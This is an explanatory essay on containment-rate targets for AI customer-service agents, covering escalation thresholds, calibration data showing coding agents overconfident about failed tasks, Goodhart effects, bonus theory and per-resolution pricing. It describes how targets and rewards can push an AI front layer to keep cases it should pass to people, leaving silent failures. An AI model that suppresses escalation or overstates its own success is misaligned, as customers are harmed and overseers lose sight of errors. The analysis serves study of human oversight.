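# Containment Targets and Human Oversight of AI Agents: What Happens When Automation Is Scored on Avoiding Escalation

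## Containment rates and when a case should go to a human

A containment rate is the share of cases that an automated system finishes without passing them to a person. The measure comes from customer service, where a chatbot or voice bot answers first and staff take the cases it passes on. Firms now handle invoices, procurement requests and content moderation in much the same way, using AI agents instead of chatbots. The front layer is the automated system that receives each case first. An escalation is the transfer of a case or decision from the front layer to a person, which call centres also call a handoff or transfer. A contained case is one that ends without an escalation, whether or not the problem was solved.

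Many organisations set a goal for the containment rate, base bonuses or vendor payments on it, or train the system with a reward that rises with it. Any of these is a containment target. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If that is true of containment, human oversight is at stake as well as service quality, because escalated cases are often most of what the people in charge see of the system's work.

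### Oversight by exception

In a two-tier arrangement, AI agents take cases first and people receive the exceptions. The share that reaches people varies widely. Tom Eggemeier, who runs the customer-service software company Zendesk, says people handle 10 to 20 per cent of cases at its most advanced customers and AI agents resolve the rest (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). Across the whole industry, the research firm Gartner (2022) estimated that AI automated only 1.6 per cent of contact-centre interactions, and expected that to rise to one in ten by 2026.

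People can also supervise the AI directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a system that Alibaba introduced on its shopping platform Taobao in 2024. Fewer than 10 per cent of chats were standard enough for the AI, and each of those had an assigned worker who supervised it and could take over at any time. Because each worker could watch only a limited number of chats, Alibaba added an algorithm that tracked the AI's progress and escalated the chats that looked likely to fail. Although every AI chat had a supervisor, workers mostly attended to the ones the algorithm flagged.

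The idea of escalating only exceptional cases dates back at least to Frederick W. Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903). Under his exception principle, subordinates handle whatever is normal and the manager looks only at what departs from it. Garicano (2000) gave a formal economic version in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, which showed that a hierarchy of knowledge is a natural way to organise work when it is hard to match problems with people who can solve them. Production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems, specialists learn to solve the rare, hard ones, and each level passes up what it cannot solve. Both schemes work only if the lower level recognises when a case is beyond it and has no reason to keep the case anyway.

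### What the containment rate counts

The formula is short:

containment rate = contained cases / all cases that entered the front layer

Vendors' dashboards report the containment rate beside several other rates. People often use the names interchangeably but shouldn't, because an unhappy customer who closes the chat window raises some of the rates and lowers others. The definitions of the last three rates below follow Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference*, a glossary for firms that build agents with its tools.

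| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Effect of a customer who gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Cases that end without escalation | All cases that entered the front layer | Raises it |
| Escalation | Sessions handed to a person | Sessions in which the user engaged | Lowers it |
| Deflection | Requests resolved by self-service instead of by a person | Incoming requests | Lowers it if someone checks the outcome; otherwise raises it |
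| Resolution | Sessions with a resolved outcome, confirmed or implied | Sessions in which the user engaged | Lowers it, unless silence counts as success |

The "implied" in the last row means that, under Microsoft's definition, a session can count as resolved when the user never answers the closing question and the agent's own logic infers success. Microsoft tracks a separate abandon rate for sessions that go 60 minutes without activity, resolution or escalation, and describes it as the "fail-quietly signal". The accuracy of both rates therefore depends on how well the logic distinguishes users who went silent because their problem was solved from those who gave up.

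Containment rates also depend on the denominator. Containment equals one minus the escalation rate only if both rates are calculated from the same pool of cases. Suppose 1,000 people open a chat, 200 leave after the greeting, and 160 of the remaining 800 reach a person. The escalation rate among engaged users is 20 per cent, which suggests 80 per cent containment. Counted over everyone who opened the chat, containment is 84 per cent, and the extra four points come entirely from people who said nothing. Platforms differ in which sessions they count. Google Cloud's *Virtual agent platform* computes escalation as a percentage of conversations, while another Google Cloud analytics view has an "Other" category for sessions that neither reached a live agent nor ended properly, such as when a user types "Hi" and leaves.

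A contained case can therefore be any of the following:

- a case that the front layer solved;
- a case that the customer abandoned;
- a case that the front layer answered wrongly, with or without the customer noticing;
- a case that the customer took to another channel, for instance by phoning or going to a shop.

A containment rate counts customers who leave in frustration the same way as customers who leave satisfied, although only the satisfied customers are successes. Andrade points this out in *Beyond deflection*, a blog post for the contact-centre vendor Talkdesk. He has a product to sell that tells the two groups apart, but the point follows from the formula. He also describes the opposite error. A bank customer asks for a balance, then for recent transactions, and then disputes a charge. The AI handles the first two requests and properly escalates the third, but the whole session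 is counted as a failure.

Some vendors have begun to record whether contained conversations were also resolved. *Project insights*, the documentation for Kore.ai's agent platform, defines the containment rate as the percentage of sessions resolved without human escalation, but the platform's outcome chart has three categories: resolved, escalated, and "contained-unresolved", where the AI handled the conversation but it is unclear whether it helped. Google Cloud's list of outcomes is more detailed, with separate entries for abandoned, partially resolved, redirected and unknown conversations.

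Another common check is whether the customer comes back. Microsoft counts a case as resolved at first contact if no return contact follows within seven days. Repeat contact rates need a baseline, though. In the Taobao data, customers got in touch again about the same issue within seven days after 43 per cent of chats, and people handled the great majority of those chats from start to finish. An automated front layer with many repeat contacts may therefore be doing no worse than the staff it replaced. Wang and colleagues found that the AI had little effect on repeat contacts but lowered customers' ratings substantially, so a deployment judged only on repeat contacts could look harmless.

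A high containment rate is not suspicious in itself, and it can accompany better service. The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) automated a weekly average of 84.4 to 87.8 per cent of its work over four weeks, and customer satisfaction barely changed. The evidence of better service came from an earlier controlled trial, in which domain experts read conversations and found at least one consultation error in 9.3 per cent of those they assessed, compared with 25.9 per cent in the control group.

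### Why firms want a high rate

Labour can make up as much as 95 per cent of what a contact centre spends, according to Gartner's 2022 figure, and Gartner analyst Fernandez (2025), in *Market Trend*, also attributes most customer service costs to personnel. Containing a case avoids paying a person to handle it, at least initially.

Service budgets now assume that AI will save money. In a survey of 199 service leaders in April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) found that spending on AI had risen by 38 per cent while total service budgets had grown by 2 per cent. Leaders funded the increase by taking money from labour and overhead. A manager who has already given up staff positions needs the AI to keep cases from reaching the remaining staff.

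Pricing can also discourage escalation. Since August 2024, Zendesk has charged for each automated resolution, at $1.50 for committed volumes or $2 for pay-as-you-go, and it charges nothing for a case that goes to a person. This is a stricter test than containment, because the conversation must stay closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation must confirm that the agent dealt with the issue. But the conversation can also stay closed because the customer gave up and phoned instead, and then only the AI evaluation can prevent it from being counted as resolved. Zendesk's newer plan, still in early access, charges from 99 cents for a resolved issue whether AI, a person or both resolved it, so Zendesk loses no revenue when a person resolves an escalated case.

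The cost argument for containment may weaken. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, more than many offshore human agents, as data centres become more expensive, vendors stop subsidising their prices and the AI takes on more complicated cases. It also expects rules on access to a human to increase the volume of contacts handled by staff by 30 per cent by 2028. These forecasts come from a firm that sells advice on the subject, but if they are right, some firms will have spent years raising their containment rates after doing so stopped saving them money.

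### The escalation threshold

The only reason given so far for escalating less is that human review costs money. Errors cost money too, which is a reason to escalate more. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between acting and escalating, gives a simple rule for balancing these costs in a yes-or-no task.

Let p be the probability that the front layer is right about a case. Let c_l be the cost of the human time an escalation uses, and c_w the cost of a wrong decision that goes through, where c_w > c_l. Assume for now that the person always gets the case right.

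- If the front layer escalates, the cost is c_l.
- If the front layer keeps the case, the expected cost is (1 - p) × c_w.

Escalation is cheaper when c_l < (1 - p) × c_w. Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives the rule:

escalate when p < 1 - c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a person costs $8 and an error costs $40, the threshold is 1 - 8/40 = 0.8, and the front layer should hand over any case it has more than a one-in-five chance of getting wrong. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.99 when an error costs 100 times as much as a person's time, and 0.5 when an error costs twice as much. Handing over a case below the threshold is a correct escalation, and keeping it is a suppressed escalation.

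The rule also applies beyond chatbots. *Act or Escalate?* points out that an agent has already made an escalation decision when it calls a tool or commits a change to a codebase without asking. The study also finds a model's actual threshold, the level of accuracy at which it switches from mostly escalating to mostly acting, and compares it with the threshold the rule gives.

The escalation rule should also allow for human mistakes. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the threshold for a small AI model that can defer to a larger, fallible one, and the algebra is the same if a person replaces the larger model. If the person is right with probability q, the expected cost of escalating is c_l + (1 - q) × c_w, and the threshold becomes q - c_l/c_w. With the costs above and a person who is right 95 times in 100, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.75. Shaikh also adds a term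 for the computing cost of finishing the job, which slightly favors early escalation when much work remains.

His base model treats q as the same for every case, but the Taobao experiment gives a reason to doubt this in customer service. When the algorithm escalated a chat because the issue was beyond the AI, the worker who took over kept up the quality of service. When it escalated because the customer was already angry, the takeover worked less well, partly because workers wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Delay had lowered q in these cases, and quality suffered less when supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, before the customer became frustrated. The lower q is therefore not a reason to escalate fewer angry customers, although applying the formula mechanically would lower the threshold and have that effect.

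The cost of an error is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. For content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, priced a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate, and a missed error at the business a firm would lose as customers left. They set the ratio of review cost to error cost at about 0.64. The plain rule would then escalate only below 0.36, but their cost function charges for missed errors and gives credit for caught ones, which raises the break-even point to 0.68. The threshold that did best on their validation data was near 0.5. All three thresholds come from the same two prices, so when a firm announces an escalation threshold, it is worth asking how it counted missed and caught errors.

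The rule determines which cases should go to people, and the containment rate follows from that. A month with more hard cases should have a lower rate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this view to agents' actions. It measures the escalation rate against a target band rather than minimising it, because the best rate depends on policy and on the threats an organisation faces.

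### What over- and underconfidence do to the threshold

The front layer has only an estimate of p, which it compares with the threshold. If its estimates are calibrated, so that it is right on, for example, 80 per cent of the cases it rates at 80 per cent, this rule gives the lowest expected cost. *Act or Escalate?* shows that expected cost rises with the size of the miscalibration, whether the estimates are too high or too low.

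An overconfident front layer keeps cases that it should hand over. If the threshold is 0.8 and the front layer estimates a 0.85 probability of being right on a case where the true probability is 0.6, it keeps the case at an expected cost of 0.4 × $40 = $16, when a person would have cost $8. An underconfident front layer wastes people's time. If it escalates a case that it would get right 99 times in 100, the firm pays $8 to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents, and a long run of such cases tires the reviewers. Reviewers can see when an escalation was needless, but they never see the cases that the front layer wrongly keeps.

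In the one large test of coding agents at hand, the agents erred mostly by being overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models of the time attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software changes. Each model then estimated whether a finished solution was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
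|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the methods tested, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. A front layer that used those estimates with a threshold of 0.7 would have kept more than three-fifths of its failures instead of passing them to a human. Only 11 per cent of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3. Asking the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the share of failures with a confident estimate from 72 to 45 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, and these tasks were at the edge of what the tested models could do, so the gap may be a different size for routine customer queries.

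Training can narrow the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating, at each step of a simulated household task, a confidence that matched how the whole attempt turned out. The average gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did its tasks as well as before. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

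The rule requires calibrated estimates, and Shaikh proves that calibration limits how much a front layer can lose by using estimates in place of true probabilities. But calibration is not enough. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction made GPT's estimates almost perfectly calibrated, but the original estimates were little better than chance at separating successes from failures, and rescaling does not change their order. If a front layer gave every case the true average probability, its estimates would be calibrated but useless for choosing which cases to escalate.

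### A month of 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a firm receives 10,000 cases a month, of which 9,000 are routine and 1,000 are hard. The AI gets 1 per cent of the routine cases and 40 per cent of the hard ones wrong. A person costs $8 per case and always gets it right, and an error costs $40, so the threshold is 0.8 as before. The AI's chance of being right is 0.99 on routine cases, well above the threshold, and 0.6 on hard cases, well below it. The example assumes that the front layer can tell the two kinds apart, and it leaves out that layer's running costs.

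| Policy | Containment rate | Uncaught errors | Labour | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 0 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Escalate every hard case | 90% | 90 | $8,000 | $3,600 | $11,600 |
| Meet a 97% containment target | 97% | 370 | $2,400 | $14,800 | $17,200 |
| Escalate nothing | 100% | 490 | $0 | $19,600 | $19,600 |

The second row follows the threshold rule. If management instead sets a containment target of 97 per cent, only 300 cases can go to people, so the front layer keeps 700 of the hard ones and gets 280 of them wrong. Labour costs fall by $5,600, but the cost of errors rises by $11,200, twice the saving. A department that pays for labour but not for errors would still see its costs fall.

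The first row shows why nobody sends every case to a human. Automation saves this firm more than $60,000 a month even under the bad target, and the dispute is only over the last few percentage points of containment.

The result depends on how much an error costs. If a mistake cost less than $20, the $8 cost of using a person would exceed the expected loss on a hard case, and the firm would do best to escalate nothing. A 97 per cent target therefore makes sense for this firm only if its errors are cheap, which might be true of questions about opening hours but is hard to believe of a wrongly refused refund.

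The result also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an upgrade cuts its error rate on hard cases from 40 to 15 per cent. Its probability of getting those cases right is now 0.85, which is above the threshold, so the front layer should keep them all. Containment rises to 100 per cent, with 240 errors and a total cost of $9,600, the lowest so far. The old system could also have reached 100 per cent containment, but at more than twice the cost.

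## Why a containment target suppresses escalations that should happen

In the example of 10,000 cases, a 97 per cent containment target left the firm worse off even though its labour bill fell. The argument that targets tend to lead firms into this position has four steps:

1. The containment rate counts cases in which no person took part, whether or not anyone solved the problem.
2. A firm can therefore raise the rate without solving more problems.
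3. Raising it that way is often cheaper than solving more problems.
4. A target gives somebody a reason to take the cheaper way.

### Objections to the four steps

A firm that only watches its containment rate can fairly treat it as a proxy for resolution. A better AI solves more problems and escalates fewer, so containment and resolution rise together, and containment is much easier to count. Goodhart's original remark applies once the firm makes containment a target. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) report it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

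Customers also seem unlikely to put up with a bot that keeps their cases without solving them. Some will insist on a person, which lowers the containment rate. Others give up and try again later, which can raise it. Suppose 100 customers use a bot and 90 of them never reach a person. Ten of the 90 come back with the same problem, and the bot again neither solves it nor passes them on. If each visit counts as a case, those ten return visits raise containment from 90 out of 100 to 100 out of 110, or 90.9 per cent.

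Solving more problems means correcting help articles, connecting the bot to the refund system, or buying and testing a better model, whereas keeping more cases can be as simple as changing one number. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to below 0.6 makes the front layer keep every hard case from then on. The firm may lose money overall, but a manager who answers for labour doesn't bear that loss if another department pays for the refunds. The loss removes the incentive to keep hard cases only where one person answers for both costs. The incentive also weakens as models improve, because a cheap upgrade that solves hard cases leaves less to gain from keeping them unsolved.

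The threshold rule already gives the example firm 90 per cent containment, so a target of 85 per cent would change nothing. Any target above 90 per cent forces the front layer to keep cases that it should hand over, unless the AI gets better or the cases get easier. The highest safe target depends on how many cases are hard. In a month with 1,500 hard cases instead of 1,000, the rule gives 85 per cent containment, so a 90 per cent target that was harmless the month before now requires the front layer to suppress 500 escalations. A fixed target therefore does the most damage in the months when the most cases need a person.

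### Which kinds of Goodhart failure apply

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to how the link between a goal and its measure breaks.

The mildest kind is regressional. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose a firm tries several chatbots and keeps the one with the highest containment rate, which counts both customers whose problems were solved and customers who gave up. If those two shares vary equally from bot to bot and are unrelated, a bot that beats the average by 10 points on containment will typically beat it by only 5 on problems solved. The firm overrates its new bot but still gets one that is better than average.

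*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same basic model and finds that the effect stays weak when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme values of the noise are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This result doesn't apply directly to containment rates, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. A firm comparing bots could still see something similar if the few with exceptionally high rates were the ones that gave customers no way to reach a person.

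In extremal failures, the measure tracks the goal over the range that people have observed but not beyond it. At the example firm, this change happens at 90 per cent containment. Each additional case the front layer keeps below that point is routine, and keeping it saves $7.60 after allowing for errors, while each additional case above it is hard, and keeping it loses $8. A manager who had watched costs fall as containment rose from 50 to 90 per cent would reasonably expect them to keep falling at 97 per cent.

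Causal failures come from the actions of whoever set the goal. One variety, metric manipulation, means changing the measure directly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores. A firm that removes the "speak to a person" button does something similar. Removing the button is worse, because altering a score doesn't change what the student knows, but some customers needed the button.

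Adversarial failures involve a second party with its own goals. The relevant type here is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. One party pays another to raise a measure, and the second raises it in a way the first overlooked. A vendor paid for each contained case, or a department head with a containment bonus, could do this without intending any harm.

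The case against containment targets rests mostly on the causal and adversarial kinds, because in both somebody changes which cases reach people. The extremal kind explains why a firm may not notice in time. Regressional error would exist even if nobody tampered with an escalation, so on its own it justifies discounting the reported rate but not dropping the target.

### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

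Economists reached a similar conclusion about bonuses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

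Applied to a front layer, the two tasks are containing cases, which the firm can count, and getting answers right, which for now it cannot observe. The team that runs the system divides its effort between them. The best bonus for each unit of measured performance is then:

bonus = (B1 - B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r × σ² × (C11 - C12²/C22))

B1 is what a little more effort on containment is worth to the firm, and B2 is the same for correctness. C11 and C22 describe how the team's cost of effort rises on each task separately, and C12 describes how much work on one task makes work on the other harder. The team's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure. The denominator is at least 1, so it can shrink the bonus but cannot change its sign.

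The top half of the formula determines whether there should be a bonus at all. C12/C22 is how much work on correctness the team gives up for each extra unit of work on containment. Suppose an extra hour on containment is worth $80 to the firm and displaces half an hour of work on correctness, which is worth $200 an hour. The top half is then $80 - $100 = -$20, so the firm should not reward containment. In theory it should even fine the team for containment, but the team can lower its containment rate without extra effort by escalating everything. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus in such cases can be zero.

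They prove a starker result for a case where a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care or courtesy. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. Any bonus would make an hour spent on finishing on time worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder would spend every hour on finishing on time. The proof assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, since otherwise a bonus would have no good work to displace. That assumption seems right for most support teams.

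The formula also shows when a containment bonus helps. Some work, such as writing clearer help articles, makes the bot's answers more accurate and lets it finish more cases, so C12 is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger. A new deployment probably has plenty of such work to do. Once the articles are in order, the remaining work is more likely to raise containment at the expense of correctness.

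Besides weaker bonuses, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. Escalation is hard to split this way, because a single decision to keep a case affects both containment and the chance of an error.

### How a target reaches the front layer

A target affects customers only once somebody changes the system. The crudest change is to make a human hard to reach, by moving the button into a submenu or having the bot ask for the problem again whenever a customer types "agent". The AI still judges each case the same way, but impatient customers drop out, and their problems are not necessarily the easy ones. Few customers would welcome this change, since 84 per cent of consumers in a Zendesk survey that Tutova cites still wanted a human option to be available.

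Customers are less likely to notice a lowered escalation threshold, but an auditor can easily check it if the system has an explicit one. The auditor can compare the old and new values with the costs of a review and an error. Instructions in a prompt are harder to assess. For example, "Offer two solutions before you mention a colleague" is sensible for a forgotten password, but the bot may also apply it to a report of fraud, where it is a bad rule.

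A developer can also retrain the model with a reward for every conversation that ends without an escalation. Nobody needs to write a rule about escalation, and an auditor has no single setting to check. Whether a model responds to this reward the way employees respond to a bonus is a separate question.

### A bank's penalty for transferring calls

Human call-centre staff provide good evidence that people pass on fewer cases when doing so counts against them. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a mid-size US bank whose call centre serves about 3 million consumers and small businesses. In late 2017 its managers found that some staff transferred 3.8 per cent of their calls about online banking access and others 36.9 per cent. On 1 April 2018 the managers introduced a scorecard that helped determine bonuses and shifts.

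Hathaway (2022) explains in a trade article that every call starts at 80 points. The agent gains up to 20 points for resolving or transferring the call in less than 85 per cent of the average handling time, and loses 20 for any transfer. Managers wanted agents to pass on long problems quickly and deal with short ones themselves. But an agent who has missed the time limit scores 80 for solving the problem and 60 for transferring it, so the rule discourages late transfers even when the agent has run out of ideas.

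The median transfer rate for these calls fell from 13.6 per cent in the six months before the change to 8.9 per cent in the six months after. Over twelve months on either side, it fell from 13.9 to 9.8 per cent, and Hathaway writes that the reduction lasted for well over a year. Rates fell substantially across most of the distribution, but not above the 85th percentile, among the agents who transferred calls most often and presumably worried managers most. The comparison has no group of agents who kept the old scorecard, so other changes at the bank may have contributed.

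Some drop in transfers was expected because they had become more expensive for agents. To test whether people cut back by more than the money justifies, Hathaway and colleagues ran an online experiment with 273 participants. Each participant handled a series of customer requests within a limited time. The first attempt at a request took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of success. After a failure, the participant could make a second attempt, which always worked but took longer, or transfer the request and start a new one. Participants earned 100 points for each request they solved. One group could transfer requests freely, while the other lost 10 points per transfer.

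The design works because a longer second attempt can offset the penalty. Without a penalty, always transferring earns an average of 50 points per request in 10 units of time, or 5 points per unit. If the second attempt takes 25 units, never transferring earns 100 points in an average of 22.5 units, or 4.44 per unit, so transferring earns 12.5 per cent more. With the penalty, always transferring earns 4.5 points per unit, and if the second attempt takes 30 units, never transferring earns 4. The advantage is again 12.5 per cent, so a participant who cared only about points should behave the same way in both conditions.

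| Gain from transferring (no penalty / penalty) | Transfer rate, no penalty | Transfer rate, penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 23.8% | 68% | 66% | 2 points |
| 12.5% / 12.5% | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| -12.5% / -10% | 36% | 29% | 7 points |

Participants with the penalty transferred less in every pair. In a statistical model fitted to all the conditions, the penalty reduced transfers by 14.4 percentage points when transferring and continuing paid equally well. That is larger than any gap in the table, which covers decisions with a right answer, and the gap nearly vanished when the right answer was worth most. Hathaway and colleagues tested whether dislike of losses or short-sightedness could explain the result and found that neither was enough. They think that people faced with a complicated calculation take a shortcut and avoid whatever carries a penalty. Consistent with that explanation,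 participants who did worse on the comprehension questions transferred less under the penalty. In a second experiment, 121 people had to take account of whether other customers were waiting, and they showed no such bias.

The penalty changed the direction of people's mistakes but did not make them worse at the task overall. Without a penalty, participants wrongly transferred requests about as often as they wrongly kept them, but with one they leaned towards keeping requests. They chose the better option 65.6 per cent of the time without the penalty and 67.1 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

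Neither result is evidence of harm to customers. In the experiment, the second attempt always solves the problem, so a participant who wrongly keeps a request only wastes time. At the bank, many of the transfers that disappeared may have been unnecessary, and callers who aren't transferred don't have to explain themselves twice. Hathaway and colleagues suspect that the rate fell too far, but they draw no firm conclusion about performance in the field. Their results support the last step of the argument, that pressure to avoid handoffs reduces them, and also show that a visible penalty can reduce handoffs by more than its size warrants.

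### Contracts that charge per resolution

More vendors are adopting fees like Zendesk's, which depend on the AI finishing a case. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23 per cent of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18 per cent six months earlier. OpenAI has begun to offer some large customers outcome-based pricing for work such as support conversations, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. The software company HubSpot used to charge $1 per conversation, however it ended, and now charges 50 cents per resolved conversation.

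Much depends on what counts as resolved, which HubSpot's announcement doesn't define. Other vendors are more precise. For *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin got a formal definition from an executive at Salesforce, which sells a customer-service bot called Help Agent. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* sets out the rules for its own bot, which is free for now but will later be charged per resolution. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, a post on a Spanish blog about start-ups, describes the terms of Fin, the Intercom bot that made this kind of pricing popular.

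| Product | Price per resolution | What counts as resolved | Does a customer's silence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer gets an answer and doesn't write again for 24 hours | Yes |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | At least two turns of messages, no explicitly negative final feedback, and either no escalation or explicitly positive feedback | Yes, after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call |
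| Zendesk automated resolutions | $1.50 or $2 | The conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the bot dealt with the issue | Only if the AI evaluation agrees |
| Atlassian's service agent | Free for now | A complete answer, no handoff or new work item, and a language model judges the issue resolved | Only if the language model agrees |

None of these definitions requires the customer to say that the problem is solved. In its launch announcement, Salesforce promises no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal definition, that promise covers only customers who say they are unhappy or ask for a person. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive answered that Salesforce cannot see why a customer leaves or what happens next. If a buyer disputes a bill, Salesforce can supply the transcripts,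 which will show whether it applied its rules correctly but may not show whether the customer's problem went away.

Velasco objects that the company certifying the outcome also gets paid for it. The kind of AI evaluation that Zendesk and Atlassian use is better than counting a customer's silence as a resolution, but it is still part of the vendor's own system.

The vendor's interest in keeping a case can be written in the same way as the escalation threshold. Let f be the fee, s the probability that a case the bot keeps will count as resolved, and k what it costs the vendor to carry on with the conversation. The vendor earns nothing from an escalation, so it gains by keeping the case whenever s × f > k, or:

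keep when s > k/f

With a fee of $2 and a running cost of 20 cents, the vendor gains from keeping any case with more than a 10 per cent chance of counting as resolved. The example firm wants to keep only cases that the AI has at least an 80 per cent chance of getting right. The gap widens further when customers with wrong answers say nothing, because their cases count as resolved. If the AI gets a hard case right 60 per cent of the time and half the customers with wrong answers say nothing, the case has an 80 per cent chance of counting as resolved (s = 0.8). The vendor can then expect to make $1.40 from it after costs, while the firm expects to lose $16 through errors.

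Vendors also face pressure to escalate. They pay for conversations that fail, which gives them a reason to hand over a hopeless case early. Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21 when it began selling them for 99 cents, so at first it lost money on each additional one, although Rike and Buchanan report that Fin's margins later became healthy. The buyer may also control when the bot escalates, and can cancel the contract if customers are unhappy. The threat of cancellation works only to the extent that the buyer knows about the errors.

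Other ways of pricing AI agents avoid the problem. Salesforce also sells its AI by the action, and its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists a standard action at 20 credits, or about 10 cents. A vendor paid this way earns money for the work it did before an escalation, though it also has a reason to take more steps than it needs. HubSpot charges $1 for each lead that its sales bot recommends to the buyer's staff, which gives it a reason to refer too many leads rather than too few.

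### Measuring resolution instead of containment

The most common reply is that firms should measure resolution instead of containment. By 2026 much of the industry agreed, at least in public. *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution* (Knight, 2026) reports on a September summit with Cisco, Talkdesk, Zoom and Five9, which all sell contact-centre systems. The analyst Zeus Kerravala called resolution and its quality "the new unit of value", and he and a fellow analyst recommended scorecards that also cover customer satisfaction, effort and cost.

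Switching from containment to resolution does remove the worst incentives. A customer who gives the bot a bad rating, or comes back angry the next day, counts as a success under containment but usually as a failure under resolution. Hiding the option to reach a human therefore raises the score less than it did, because some of the customers who can't find it will complain.

Tracking repeat contacts works less well for customers who don't complain. Someone who gives up and moves to a competitor never contacts the firm again, so the firm scores one of its most expensive failures as a success. A customer who asks for a refund and believes the bot when it says the rules forbid one will also stay quiet. If the bot was wrong, this is a silent failure, meaning a contained case that the front layer handled wrongly and the firm recorded as a success or did not record at all. A language model that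 grades the transcript will find a clear and complete answer. To catch the mistake, it would need the refund rules and the order details.

Paying a vendor per resolution can reward the wrong decision even if the firm detects every error. Suppose the example firm does, and pays its vendor $2 for each case the AI truly solves. If the front layer escalates all 1,000 hard cases, the vendor earns nothing from them. If the front layer keeps them all, it solves 600 and the vendor earns $1,200, but the firm loses $16,000 to errors while saving $8,000 in labour. Because the vendor loses nothing when the AI fails, it has a financial incentive to have the AI attempt every case.

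The same thing happens inside a firm that judges its own team by the share of cases the AI resolves. That share is 89.1 per cent when the front layer escalates every hard case and 95.1 per cent when it escalates nothing. If the firm counts every resolved case, whether the AI or a person solved it, escalation gives the higher score, 99.1 per cent compared with 95.1 per cent without it. Zendesk's newer plan similarly charges the same whether the AI or a person resolves the issue. Used alone, the wider measure would favour sending everything to people, which in the example gives 100 per cent resolution at $80,000 a month, so a firm needs to weigh it against the cost of labour.

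Adding more measures to the scorecard is only a partial fix. The bank's scorecard already included several customer satisfaction components, and transfers still fell by about a third. Those components may have kept agents from holding on to calls that needed an expert, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

A contract could instead charge the vendor for mistakes. If the vendor earns f for a correct resolution and pays d for a wrong one, then, ignoring running costs, it gains by keeping a case when p × f > (1 - p) × d, or when p > d/(f + d). This matches the firm's threshold of 0.8 when d is four times f, so a vendor that earns $2 for each correct resolution would owe $8 for each wrong one. However, the firm could collect only for errors it found, and a customer who has accepted a wrong answer will not report it.

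## Whether the argument carries over from call centres to AI agents

The bank's staff transferred fewer calls once transfers counted against them. The best reason to doubt that AI agents do the same is that software has no bonus or shift to protect. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that a firm removes the human agent's distortion when it moves the routing decision to an algorithm.

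The objection is right about one kind of front layer: a program that compares its estimate of p with a threshold, such as 0.8, set by a manager who pays for both reviews and errors. The program gains nothing by keeping a case. It also lacks the bias that Hathaway and colleagues found in their experiment, where people avoided a penalised option even when it paid as well as the alternative.

The usual reply is that the distortion moves into the objective used to tune or train the algorithm. This is only half convincing for a program with an explicit threshold. A manager with a containment target can still lower the threshold, and the program will then suppress escalations more consistently than any employee would. But an auditor can spot the change and the manager can reverse it the same afternoon, which nobody can do with the habits of several hundred call-centre staff.

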